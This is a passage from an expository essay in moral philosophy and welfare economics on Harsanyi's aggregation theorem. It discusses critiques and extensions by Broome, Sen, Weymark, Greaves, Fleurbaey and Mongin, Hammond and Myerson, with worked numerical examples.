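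The economist Ken Binmore offers the preferencist another defense, arguing that social evolution makes extended preferences converge in the long run because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. In his model, people end up attributing stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power, so a utilitarian distribution gives the powerful the largest share. Broome objects that Binmore explains why people will come to believe that the powerful benefit more, but gives no reason to think the belief is true.

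Broome's argument is a stronger objection to preference-based utilitarianism than to the theorem. If Nebel is right, the theorem needs no comparisons between people. A preference utilitarian could also stipulate a common scale, as relative utilitarians do, but this means deciding how much each person's gains count, which people's preferences don't settle. Reading the theorem in terms of betterness doesn't supply the comparisons either, but it leaves room for a theory of well-being that does.

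### How well the axioms fit betterness

Suppose Ann is choosing between three bicycles. B costs £20 more than A and is very slightly better made, and C costs £20 more than B and is very slightly better still. Ann prefers A to B and B to C, because she would rather save £20 than pay for a difference she can barely notice. But she prefers C to A, because that difference is obvious and well worth £40. Most economists would call these circular preferences irrational, but people can certainly have them.

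Broome regards it as a fact of logic that "better than" cannot form a cycle, because the comparative of any property is transitive: if A is wetter than B and B is wetter than C, then A is wetter than C. So although Ann can have all three preferences, the corresponding claims about which bicycle is better for her cannot all be true. McCarthy notes that some writers, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, criticise transitivity. One reason for doubt is that different considerations may matter for different pairs. For example, price might decide between A and B, and quality between A and C. Broome's argument therefore depends on "better" expressing the same property in all three comparisons. This is more plausible for "better for Ann, all things considered" than for her preferences, which nobody expects to reflect a single property.

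The logic of comparatives supports only one of the axioms, transitivity. Broome says that betterness relations satisfy the axioms, "or many of them at least". He later took it to be obvious that some pairs of lives have no determinate ranking (Broome 2023, *Publications to 5 July 2023*). Independence needs its own defence, and the argument from the biased coin provides one without mentioning rationality.

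Continuity becomes more controversial. Let a be a very good life, a⁺ a slightly better one, and z a life of long enslavement or severe pain. Continuity implies that some lottery that almost certainly gives a⁺, and otherwise gives z, is better for a person than getting a for certain. McCarthy insists that this is a substantive judgement about value, on which reasonable people differ, although writers often call continuity a technical assumption.

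### One problem under two descriptions

Harsanyi's theorem can seem to solve the problem of aggregation, which is to combine how things go for each person into an overall judgement. On McCarthy's reconstruction of how this would work, we use psychology to find out what people prefer, once irrational and sadistic preferences are filtered out. We then take what a person prefers to be what is better for her, and the theorem determines what is better overall.

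McCarthy thinks this underestimates how much evaluation the first two steps involve. Working out what someone prefers may already require assumptions about what is worth wanting, and equating what she prefers with what is better for her is highly controversial. Ranking lotteries for one person also involves aggregation, since it combines what each possible outcome would be like for her into a single judgement.

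A two-person example shows how closely the two problems are connected. Suppose well-being levels 0, 1 and 4 mean the same for Ann and Bob, and the same things make a gamble better or worse for each of them. Someone judges that (1, 1) is exactly as good as (0, 4).

1. By impartiality, (4, 0) is as good as (0, 4), and so as good as (1, 1).
2. By independence, a fair coin toss between (0, 4) and (4, 0) is also as good as (1, 1).
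3. The toss gives each person an even chance of 0 or 4. If that chance were better for each of them than 1 for certain, ex ante Pareto would make the toss better than (1, 1). If it were worse for each of them, the toss would be worse.
4. So for one person, an even chance of 0 or 4 is exactly as good as 1 for certain.

Conversely, anyone who starts from the judgement in step 4 must conclude that (1, 1) and (0, 4) are equally good. Broome emphasises this link between the value of avoiding risk and the value of avoiding inequality. If the numbers measure amounts of good, a utilitarian prefers (0, 4) because its total is 4 rather than 2, and must also think the gamble better for each person than 1 for certain. A prioritarian who prefers (1, 1) must think the gamble worse for each person.

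McCarthy concludes that finding out what is better for individuals and finding out what is better overall are the same problem. The theorem makes it easier than it seemed to say what is better overall, but harder to say what is better for a person. We can start with whichever judgements seem more secure and use them to correct the others.

Continuity provides a test. Suppose someone is sure that, however large the population, it is better for everyone to live life a than for one person to live z while all the others live a⁺. Choosing the victim at random from n people gives each of them a 1-in-n chance of z. By the same reasoning as before, that gamble cannot be better for each of them than a for certain, however large n is, so continuity fails for individuals. McCarthy finds this case for rejecting continuity interesting. But people seem to accept a tiny risk of disaster for a small gain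 whenever they drive across town to a better restaurant. Anyone who thinks the trip is good for them will have to reconsider either that judgement or the one about the population.

### What Broome says about action

Even a correct ranking of lotteries does not by itself determine what people should do. Broome describes *Weighing Goods* as a book about the part of ethics concerned with good. He calls an ethical theory teleological if it holds that the pursuit of good entirely determines how people should live and act. Nonteleological theories give a role to other considerations, though most still give some role to good. A reader can therefore accept his whole account of betterness and still reject teleology.

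If someone breaks a promise, one consequence is that she has broken a promise, and a teleologist can count that as a bad feature of the outcome. Broome includes any intrinsic value of an act in the goodness of its consequences, so the boundary between teleological and other theories does not lie between acts and their consequences. In the earlier example of the water pipe, a teleologist can say that crossing the farmer's land against her will makes the outcome worse, perhaps enough to rank it below the alternative route. The councillor who wants the best option that violates no right may also vote for the alternative route, but only the teleologist derives that choice from the ranking of outcomes.

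Broome's 2008 chapter applies the same division to utilitarianism, which he splits into a theory of good and a theory of right. A utilitarian could deal with uncertainty in the theory of right, by telling people to choose the act with the greatest expected good. That rule assumes that only the expected amount of good matters, however risky the act. Broome would rather use the theory of good to judge how good each risky option is, and the theory of right to tell people to choose the option with the best prospect. Harsanyi's theorem helps with ranking the prospects, which is part of the theory of good.

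Broome returns to this question in the chapter *Right and Good* of *Weighing Lives* (2004), where he considers how far the goodness of the resulting distribution determines what one ought to do in decisions about life and death. His work on cost-benefit analysis relies on the same distinction. In a 1994 essay, which he summarises in his list of publications, he argues that such an analysis should aim to find the best available option rather than the one that ought to come about.

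### Whether "better overall" has a clear sense

Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that ethics should start from a ranking of this kind. Foot argued that talk of better states of affairs makes sense within morality, for example when a benevolent person asks how to help the most people, but that it doesn't name a standard, prior to morality, that actions must meet. Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some particular way, such as for someone or for some purpose, so "better for Ann" makes sense but "better" alone is incomplete. If they are right, Broome has the order of explanation wrong, because we would need to know what a decent person should do before we could say which outcome is better.

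Korsgaard (2025) raises a related doubt in *The Natural History of the Good*, arguing that everything good must be good for someone, and must be good because it is good for someone. Harsanyi's Pareto premise partly meets this demand, since it ties overall betterness to what is better for people. But suppose one outcome is better for Ann, another is better for Bob, and Ann's has the higher weighted sum. Ann's outcome is then better overall according to the theorem, but it is hard to say for whom it is better overall.

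Broome's defence is that betterness is an ordinary notion. He points out that we say sun is better than rain, wonder whether it would be better to change jobs, and debate the best way to cope with refugees' suffering. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Foot and Thomson could accept all three. Two are about what to do, and sun is usually better than rain for somebody's purposes.

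McCarthy replies more modestly that talk of betterness can be a harmless tool for organising the subject. An act consequentialist tells people to bring about the best available lottery, and a rule consequentialist tells them to follow the rules that would lead to the best lottery if everyone followed them. Both need a ranking, and a deontologist can use the same ranking to say which acts are wrong even though they have the best consequences. This answers the charge that the vocabulary is useless, but it doesn't show that the ranking must satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Someone who uses "better overall" only as a label for the conclusions of a moral theory has to look to that theory for reasons to accept independence or completeness.

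## Sen and Weymark's reading: a representation with no claim about welfare

Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from rankings of lotteries, and Sen objected that Harsanyi never shows that they measure welfare. Someone can raise this objection while accepting all of Harsanyi's premises, whether those are about preference or about betterness.

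In a 1976 paper that Greaves quotes, Sen grants that social welfare, measured in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, is a linear function of individual welfare measured the same way. But someone who thinks social welfare is a non-linear function of individual welfare may not be talking about those utilities. Sen agrees that they matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but denies that every discussion of welfare has to use them. He wrote in 1977 that the theorem establishes "only linearity". In 1986 he complained that the impartial observer theorem has no independent notion of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) think this complaint applies equally to the aggregation theorem.

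Mongin's version of the theorem meets Sen's separate objection about shifting weights, but it leaves the complaint about welfare unanswered.

### The square-root example

Suppose Ann's and Bob's welfare can be compared on a single scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. The group ranks lotteries by the expected unweighted sum of the two utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this function to compare (5, 5) with (10, 0), and two more outcomes make the pattern clearer.

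| Welfare of Ann and Bob | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4.00 |

All of Harsanyi's premises hold. What is better for Ann follows the expected square root of her welfare, so her ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, and so does Bob's. The group's ranking satisfies them too, and because it adds the two expected utilities it also satisfies ex ante Pareto. (The rules that broke a premise earlier took square roots of people's *utilities*. Here the square root is already part of what makes a gamble better or worse for each person.)

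The ranking is nevertheless prioritarian, so it favours equality. It puts (5, 5) above (10, 0) although total welfare is the same, and it ranks (4, 4) equal to (9, 1) although (4, 4) contains less welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the further claim that utility is a linear function of welfare.

### Weymark's and Roemer's versions

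Weymark stated the objection formally in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The expected utility axioms restrict only how a relation ranks lotteries. If U represents the ranking, so does any increasing function of U, although most such functions no longer represent it by expected values. Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example in which each person's welfare is Wᵢ = Uᵢ³. A social ranking represented by a weighted sum of the Uᵢ is then also represented by a weighted sum of the cube roots of the Wᵢ. The ranking of lotteries is the same, but the formula is not linear in welfare. Weymark concludes that the linearity has no ethical significance, because it reflects only an arbitrary decision to use one family of functions.

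Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish Weymark's point from Sen's. Sen says that utility might not measure welfare, while Weymark says that the theory doesn't require anyone to represent the ranking with these numbers. Weymark's point would hold even if there were no scale of welfare for utility to differ from.

John Roemer applies the critique to the impartial observer in a chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. His characters Alicia and Bogdan are exactly alike. Alicia gets welfare of √x from x dollars. She enjoys facing a lottery, so her welfare from one is the square root of its expected payout, which is more than the average of the square roots of the possible payouts. She cares only about her welfare, so she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected payout. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for x dollars is therefore x rather than √x.

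An observer who treats the two alike ranks divisions of money by the total amount, while a utilitarian adds the square roots of each person's amount, which measure their welfare. Suppose the options are $144 for Alicia and nothing for Bogdan, or $64 for each. The observer prefers the unequal division because 144 is more than 128, but total welfare is 12 under that division and 16 under the equal one. Utility is the square of welfare here, so adding utilities gives equality too little weight by a utilitarian's standards, whereas in Ann and Bob's case it gave equality too much.

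One can object that a full description of an outcome should include Alicia's excitement. Winning $100 in a lottery would then be a different outcome from receiving $100 for certain, and Roemer would have to rebuild the example. Ann and Bob's case avoids this problem because neither gets anything from facing a gamble.

In the same volume, Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark ask whether Harsanyi's interpretation can be defended in a richer framework. They allow comparisons of gains and losses between people, and they consider many possible lists of utility functions instead of one. They still find support for weighted utilitarianism only when they limit the utility functions to those whose expected values represent the rankings, and they argue that expected utility theory gives no good reason for that restriction.

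### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Bernoulli's hypothesis, a claim about risk that Broome attributes to a 1738 work by Daniel Bernoulli, would connect utility to welfare. The hypothesis is that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. If this is true, welfare is itself a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so utility must equal a × welfare + b, with a positive. If the weights are also equal on a common scale, adding utilities and adding welfare give the same ranking.

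Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. The hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has. If the chance of doubling were 51 per cent, the gamble would be better, however good the person's life already was.

The earlier comparison of (1, 1) with (0, 4) showed that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality link attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. This link holds whether or not Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. Let u be the function that converts each person's welfare into utility, and let it be the same for everyone. For one person, an even chance of welfare 10 or 0 is as good as x for certain when u(10) + u(0) = 2u(x). For the group, (10, 0) is as good as (x, x) under the same condition.

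| Utility of welfare w | For one person, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good as | For the group, (10, 0) is as good as |
|---|---|---|
| w | 5 for certain | (5, 5) |
| √w | 2.5 for certain | (2.5, 2.5) |
| w² | 7.07 for certain | (7.07, 7.07) |

The top row is utilitarianism, and the middle row is a form of prioritarianism. In the bottom row, a gain counts for more the better off its recipient already is. Nobody who accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality can combine entries from different rows. For example, a prioritarian about groups who thinks each person should be neutral about risks to her own welfare has to give up one of the premises, most likely ex ante Pareto. Sen's critique doesn't undermine this result, which also constrains people who don't consider themselves utilitarians.

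Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Given impartiality, the theorem requires the same function u for everyone, so a single attitude to risk must be right for all people. They find this incredible, but they think that if one attitude has to be correct, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. A prioritarian has little reason to accept this argument, because symmetry means that a unit of welfare counts the same at 2 as at 9, which she denies. One could also take the requirement that everyone have the same attitude to risk as a reason to doubt a premise.

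### Letting the hypothesis define amounts of good

Broome's main defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis treats it as a definition. We can often say that one life is better than another, but in a passage that Greaves quotes, Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better. He proposes using the hypothesis to give us one, much as he let the preferencist derive amounts from preferences between lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow his image of a balance. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for Ann as an apple for certain, it is as if a banana and a coconut in one pan weighed the same as two apples in the other, so the apple's goodness for Ann is halfway between that of the banana and that of the coconut.

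In the square-root example, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good for Ann as 2.5 for certain. On this definition, 2.5 is therefore halfway between 0 and 10 in goodness, so the example's numbers don't measure amounts of good. The outcome (5, 5) contains more good than (10, 0), and the ranking is utilitarian after all.

How convincing this is depends on whether there are other ways to give amounts of welfare a meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk go through several, most of which have obvious drawbacks:

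- Health economists sometimes ask how many people in a middling state would balance one person in a good state. That method already adds welfare across people, so it takes for granted what the theorem was meant to prove.
- Counting the years someone would need to spend in a state assumes that welfare adds up over time, which rules out diminishing returns to a longer life.
- Counting barely noticeable steps in pleasure implies that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

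The method of ranking changes directly is harder to dismiss. Without thinking about gambles, people can ask whether going from one condition to another is as great an improvement as going from a third to a fourth. If their answers are consistent enough, they fix a scale. Someone with such a scale could find that 5 is halfway between 0 and 10 and also think that an even chance of 10 or 0 is much worse for Ann than 5. That person understands the square-root example, and a definition of "amount of good" cannot show that they are mistaken, only that they need to use a different word.

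The definition also removes a disagreement that many people think is real. It makes any impartial prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises a utilitarian, because any extra weight she gives to the badly off now counts as a larger amount of good.

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse tried another argument, based on the theory of measurement. They pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory contains an operation, mixing two lotteries, as well as a ranking. Length is measured in a similar way. We can't learn how long rods are just by ordering them from short to long, but we can by laying them end to end.

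In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that he and Sen had ignored this feature, but he denies that it gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. An earlier version of the paper extends the original criticism to the theory with mixing included. The example of cubing utilities shows how such an extension can work. If we cube every utility and value an even mixture of two lotteries at the cube of the average of the cube roots of their values, every comparison comes out as before, but the value of a mixture is no longer an average. Anyone who says that mixing must correspond to averaging therefore needs a reason from outside the axioms.

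### Greaves: a word without a settled meaning

Greaves argues that Sen's question had no definite answer. Before decision theory, she suggests, "well-being" did not pick out any single measure of how much better one life is than another. She compares it to the size of cubic boxes. Everybody can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. The word "mass" was ambiguous in a similar way when Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and neither fits everything the Newtonians said about mass. A textbook that defines mass as rest mass makes the word more precise but doesn't report what Newton meant. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi should have said that he was doing the same with "well-being".

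Greaves supports this with an account of how words get their meanings. A good interpretation makes sense of what speakers say and assigns their words reasonably natural properties. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale makes good sense of what speakers say because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, and so reflects how much a change matters. If happiness depended on how fast certain neurons fire, the firing rate would be a natural quantity too, but equal increases in that rate need not matter equally. She calls her conclusion tentative.

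This explains why Harsanyi and Sen kept failing to address each other's points. Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen would have everyone choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. He called this an elaborate "camouflage operation". Sen had imagined a critic asking what his welfare numbers stood for, and answered that they reflected his own introspective views about levels of welfare and the gaps between them. Greaves thinks Harsanyi may have been demanding a measurement for every concept, a standard that would rule out much of physics, while Sen relied on introspection, which can't guarantee that a word has a definite meaning.

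If "well-being" has a definite meaning that doesn't match the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the critics are in a stronger position than they usually claim. As Greaves points out, Harsanyi would then have proved weighted utilitarianism *false*, given his premises. In the square-root example, the group ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good and (5, 5) above both, but any weighted sum of welfare puts (5, 5) exactly halfway between the other two. A hedonist who is confident that pleasures come in definite amounts can therefore reject Greaves's diagnosis, but she must then defend neutrality about risks to pleasure, give up utilitarianism, or reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

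### Fleurbaey and Mongin: adding a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare. They posit a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and has no views about risk. Initially, they assume only that each person's welfare orders outcomes as that person's preferences do. Their main assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. The proof for two people goes as follows.

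1. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the extended ranking, so a weighted sum of utilities represents it. On sure outcomes, total welfare represents it as well.
2. Two representations of one ranking must rise and fall together. So there is an increasing function f with f(w_Ann + w_Bob) = g_Ann(w_Ann) + g_Bob(w_Bob), where g_Ann is Ann's weighted utility as a function of her welfare, and likewise for Bob.
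3. Raise Ann from 3 to 4 while Bob stays at 5, and total welfare goes from 8 to 9. Raise her from 6 to 7 while Bob stays at 2, and it also goes from 8 to 9. The left side of the equation changes equally in both cases, and Bob's term cancels. Ann's step from 3 to 4 must therefore add as much utility as her step from 6 to 7.
4. The same holds for steps of every size. Given continuity, and enough possible combinations of welfare, each person's utility must be a linear function of welfare.

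Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then rank sure outcomes by a weighted sum of *welfare*. The weights are positive under strong Pareto but may be unequal. An earlier strategy reached the same result with an axiom that directly equated differences in utility with differences in welfare, and Fleurbaey and Mongin reject it as question-begging. Here the linearity follows only from all the assumptions together.

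The square-root example shows how much the result depends on the main assumption. An extension of the total-welfare ranking would have to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of square roots and also treat (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good. No positive weights satisfy both requirements, so no such extension exists if people ought to be cautious with their welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin think one can escape their conclusion only by calling the assumption irrelevant to utilitarian ethics or by rejecting the axioms or Pareto. A prioritarian seems to have another option, which is to accept the axioms and Pareto, think it correct to be cautious about welfare, and infer that the utilitarian ranks sure outcomes wrongly. The proof therefore commits utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises to Bernoulli's hypothesis, but it gives no one else a reason to become a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin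 say they are answering Sen, not trying to ground utilitarianism.

Greaves objects to this approach, arguing that if "well-being" has no definite meaning apart from utility, the extra welfare functions are uninterpreted mathematics. Even if she is right, the proof may still be useful, because the welfare functions can stand for any candidate meaning of the word. The proof then shows that the candidates that let someone rank by total welfare and also satisfy Harsanyi's premises are those that are linear in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

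### What hangs on the dispute

Two people can agree on every comparison of lotteries, including that (5, 5) is better than (10, 0), and still disagree about whether they are ranking by total welfare. Greaves calls that disagreement a storm in a teacup, which is probably right for those two people.

The name matters more when someone measures welfare differently and cites Harsanyi to justify adding it up. Suppose a hospital can give one patient ten extra years or two patients five each. Adding up years makes the options equal. For patients who are alike, Harsanyi's premises support that verdict only if five years for certain are exactly as good for each of them as an even chance of ten years or none. If the five certain years are better, the same premises imply that treating both patients is better.

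Neither side's view of the numbers determines what the hospital should do or how the councillors should vote on the water pipe. The councillor who won't run a pipe across the farmer's land can accept that utility measures welfare and still vote against the highest total, while a colleague who thinks the sum only represents a ranking can still vote for whatever ranks highest.

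## Hammond and Myerson: theorems about choice itself

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a ranking of lotteries and leaves open what anyone should do with it. Peter Hammond and Roger Myerson instead place conditions on what people may choose, and conclude that acceptable choices maximise a sum of utilities. If their conditions hold, the hospital and the council need no extra principle to get from the ranking to a decision.

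### A norm for every decision tree

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, represents a decision problem as a finite tree. Someone picks a branch at each decision node, and chance determines the branch, with known probabilities, at each chance node. Each path ends in an outcome, which Hammond calls a consequence. An ethical theory includes a behaviour norm, a function that gives the acceptable moves, always at least one, at every decision node of every tree. The norm is a choice rule for sequences of decisions, and it is defined without reference to better or worse.

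Hammond first imposes three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree, with outcomes from a given collection placed at the ends in any arrangement.
- Consistency: the acceptable moves at a node are the same whether the node belongs to the whole tree or to a smaller tree cut from it, which keeps everything from some point onwards.
- Consequentialism: if the same lotteries can be reached in two trees, the same lotteries are acceptable in both.

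Consequentialism in this sense requires more than judging acts by their consequences. The order and grouping of decisions must also make no difference unless they change what someone can bring about. The statistician Leonard Savage gives the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Hammond (2022) quotes the example in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, a newer version of his argument. The man can end up with the same things at the same prices whether he decides about the radio during the purchase or afterwards. If he would buy it during the purchase but refuse it afterwards, he violates the third condition.

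### How the ordering follows

The relation p R q means that p is acceptable when only p and q are available. At least one option in every pair must be acceptable under the norm, so R is complete.

The proof that R is transitive uses a tree that begins with a choice between accepting r and moving to a second node, which offers p and q. All three lotteries can be reached, so by consequentialism the acceptable results are the same as in a single choice from {p, q, r}.

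1. If p is acceptable from all three, it is acceptable from {p, q}. The only way to reach p in the tree is to go on and then pick it, so p must be acceptable at the second node. By consistency, it is also acceptable when that node is the whole problem.
2. If p is acceptable from all three and q is acceptable from {p, q}, then q is acceptable from all three. Going on is acceptable because it can lead to p, and q is acceptable at the second node.
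3. Now suppose p R q and q R r. The norm accepts at least one of the three. If it accepts r, step 2 (with q and r at the second node) implies that it accepts q. If it accepts q, step 2 implies that it accepts p. So p is acceptable in every case, and by step 1, p R r.

The rule that chose only x from {x, y} but only y from {x, y, z} fails at step 1.

The proof of independence uses a tree with a chance node. With probability α the tree leads to a choice between p and q, and otherwise it yields r. The available lotteries are therefore αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. By consistency, p is acceptable at the decision node exactly when it is acceptable from {p, q}. By consequentialism, the mixture containing p is acceptable in the tree exactly when it is acceptable in a direct choice between the two mixtures. The mixtures therefore rank in the same order as p and q. Hammond says in Mongin (2019), *Interview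 of Peter J. Hammond*, that he thought of using chance nodes this way in 1980, while travelling to a conference where he had planned to present something else.

Harsanyi assumed the ordering and independence. Hammond derives both from premises he hopes will seem less open to criticism. Levi, a philosopher who rejects the demand for a complete ordering, says Hammond thinks much of the controversy about ordering and independence could end if people appreciated what their consequentialism implies.

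Hammond's completeness result concerns what people may choose. Someone who thinks two lotteries cannot be compared in value may let an agent pick either, but must then treat them as tied in every comparison with a third. The three conditions also do not determine a particular ordering, since any complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence can guide behaviour that meets them.

Some of these orderings have no numerical representation. For example, a councillor who minimises the probability of violating anyone's rights, and considers expected total utility only to break ties, satisfies all three conditions. Hammond excludes her with a continuity condition, under which a move that remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach a limit is also acceptable at the limit. Suppose option A has a 50 per cent chance of violating a right and brings modest benefits, while option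 B has a slightly higher chance and brings large benefits. The councillor accepts only A, however small the difference in probability, but if the probabilities are equal she accepts only B.

With continuity, the norm must maximise the expected value of some function of outcomes. Hammond calls continuity a minor technical condition, but McCarthy's warning about it applies here too, because it excludes the moral position that rights should not be traded for benefits.

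### From an ordering to a sum

So far, Hammond has not mentioned that outcomes affect different people. He next describes an outcome as a list of personal consequences, one for each person, and stipulates that each consequence includes everything ethically relevant to that person. He then adds two conditions.

Individualistic consequentialism requires that only each person's own chances matter, not how one person's luck is correlated with another's. This requirement makes the two lotteries in the fruit proof equivalent, so a critic who objected to that step on grounds of equality will reject the requirement too.

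Individual welfarism applies to decisions that affect only one person's chances. When a decision affects only Ann's chances, the social norm must agree with a norm for Ann that doesn't depend on what Bob will get. Ann's norm also satisfies the earlier conditions, so it maximises the expected value of some function, which Hammond calls her welfare function.

These two conditions imply Pareto indifference, which Harsanyi assumed. Suppose Ann's expected welfare is the same under p and q, and so is Bob's.

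1. Replace p with a lottery that gives Ann and Bob the same individual chances as p but makes their luck independent. By individualistic consequentialism, the two are equivalent.
2. Change Ann's chances to those she has under q, and leave Bob's alone. Ann's norm accepts either set of chances, so the social norm does too.
3. Change Bob's chances in the same way, with the same result.
4. Both people now have the chances they would have under q, so the lottery is equivalent to q.

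Harsanyi's theorem then shows that the social norm maximises a weighted sum of the welfare functions. The weights are positive because the social norm follows Ann's norm when only she is affected, and Bob's when only he is affected. Hammond multiplies each person's welfare function by its weight, which turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one.

Hammond defines a person's welfare as the function whose expected value we ought to maximise when a decision affects only that person, so this sum need not be a sum of happiness or of satisfied preferences. In the square-root example, it is right to be cautious about Ann's and Bob's prospects, so Hammond's measure is the square root. That ranking meets all of his conditions, and he would say that it adds up welfare. Sen's complaint that utility may not measure welfare does not apply here, but only because Hammond has given "welfare" a different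 meaning. He admits that the resemblance to classical utilitarianism is purely formal.

Hammond acknowledges that the theory settles the form of the sum but moves all the indeterminacy into the welfare functions. He defines comparisons of welfare between people in terms of what society should choose. A person who never exists has zero welfare, and one person has higher welfare than another if society would do better to create the first person, with the life she would have, than the second. Comparisons of gains and losses reflect which changes society should accept when one person benefits and another suffers. Hammond regards these comparisons as ethical judgements. In the interview, for example, he judges that a few extra euros spent on better wine for a rich person are worth less than the same money spent on medicine for a poor mother's dying child.

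Mongin pressed Hammond on whether this rescues Harsanyi. He argued that even if a richer account of the original position fixes the weights, it assumes that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the right way to represent preferences. Hammond replied by describing a different construction, in which a single utility function covers every possible human life, and said he felt no need to defend Harsanyi. Weymark could still point out that other formulas represent the same ranking, but this matters less to Hammond than to Harsanyi, because changing the formula does not change which choices are acceptable.

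### Myerson: choosing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, gives a shorter derivation of the sum. His choice problems are sets of possible utility allocations. For Ann and Bob, each allocation is a pair of numbers with Ann's first. The sets are convex, so they contain every average of two of their members, and comprehensive, so lowering someone's utility always gives another allocation in the set. A choice function f selects one allocation, f(S), from each set S.

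Suppose problem S will arise with probability λ and problem T otherwise. A group can wait to see which it faces, or it can agree on a plan beforehand. The pairs of expected utilities that a plan can produce form the set λS + (1−λ)T. Myerson's linearity condition is

f(λS + (1−λ)T) = λf(S) + (1−λ)f(T).

Linearity requires what the group chooses when it plans ahead (the left side) to equal what it can expect if it waits (the right side). Myerson proved that any linear choice function that selects Pareto-optimal allocations is utilitarian, meaning that there are nonnegative weights, not all zero, such that f(S) maximises the weighted sum of utilities in every set S.

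In the following example, problems S and T each arise with probability one half, and no utility can be negative. In S, Ann's and Bob's utilities can add up to at most 1. In T, half of Ann's utility plus all of Bob's can add up to at most 1, so Ann could have as much as 2.

| Policy | In S | In T | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise after learning which problem arises | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.58, 0.58) |
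| Equalise expected utilities beforehand | (0, 1) | (1.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Maximise the sum | Any split of 1 | (2, 0) | Total of 1.5 |

Someone who wants Ann and Bob to be equally well off gets different results depending on whether they decide beforehand or afterwards, while someone who maximises the sum gets the same total of 1.5 either way.

Equalising afterwards means passing up two changes. In S, moving from (0.50, 0.50) to (0, 1) would lower Ann's utility by 0.50 and raise Bob's by 0.50. In T, moving from (0.67, 0.67) to (1.33, 0.33) would raise Ann's by 0.67 and lower Bob's by 0.33. Each change hurts someone, which is a reason to refuse it. But since S and T are equally likely, making both changes raises each person's expected utility by about 0.08.

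The theorem has a short proof based on the same observation. It starts with a list of every change from f(S) to another allocation in S, for every problem S. Linearity implies that the average of any two changes on the list, even from different problems, is also on the list, because it arises in some mixed problem. The list is therefore convex. Pareto optimality implies that no change on the list benefits everybody. By a standard result about convex sets, a straight line through the origin (or, with more people, a plane) then separates the list from the changes that benefit everybody. Its slope gives the weights. No change on the list has a positive weighted sum, so no alternative in any problem has a higher weighted sum than the chosen allocation.

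The same weights apply to every set, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group ranking and one list of individual utilities. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) criticise Harsanyi for claiming that his theorem yields Bentham's rule, because a utilitarian rule must cover many lists of utilities. With a single list, one cannot state the requirement that it make no difference who has which utilities. Myerson's choice function is a rule in this broader sense, although his theorem allows unequal weights.

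Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, add a converse for two people. A utilitarian function need not be linear, because several allocations can tie for the highest sum and the function must select one. They show that the linear, weakly Pareto-optimal functions are exactly the utilitarian ones with "egalitarian tie-breaking". This cannot simply mean selecting the most equal of the tied allocations, because that method is not always linear. In the example, with equal weights, it selects (0.50, 0.50) in S and (2, 0) in T, for expected utilities of (1.25, 0.25). Applied beforehand, it selects (1, 0.50), the most equal of the tied plans, which range from (1.50, 0) to (1, 0.50). Selecting the midpoint of the tied allocations works here, since it gives (1.25, 0.25) in both cases.

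The example also assumes that Ann's and Bob's utilities have a common unit. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, notes that rescaling one person's utilities can change the utilitarian choice. If we double Bob's numbers, maximising the sum gives him everything in S and produces a tie in T. We can instead require that rescaling never change the choice. According to *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, a weaker linearity condition and three of John Nash's axioms then lead to relative utilitarianism in bargaining problems.

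### What an egalitarian has to give up

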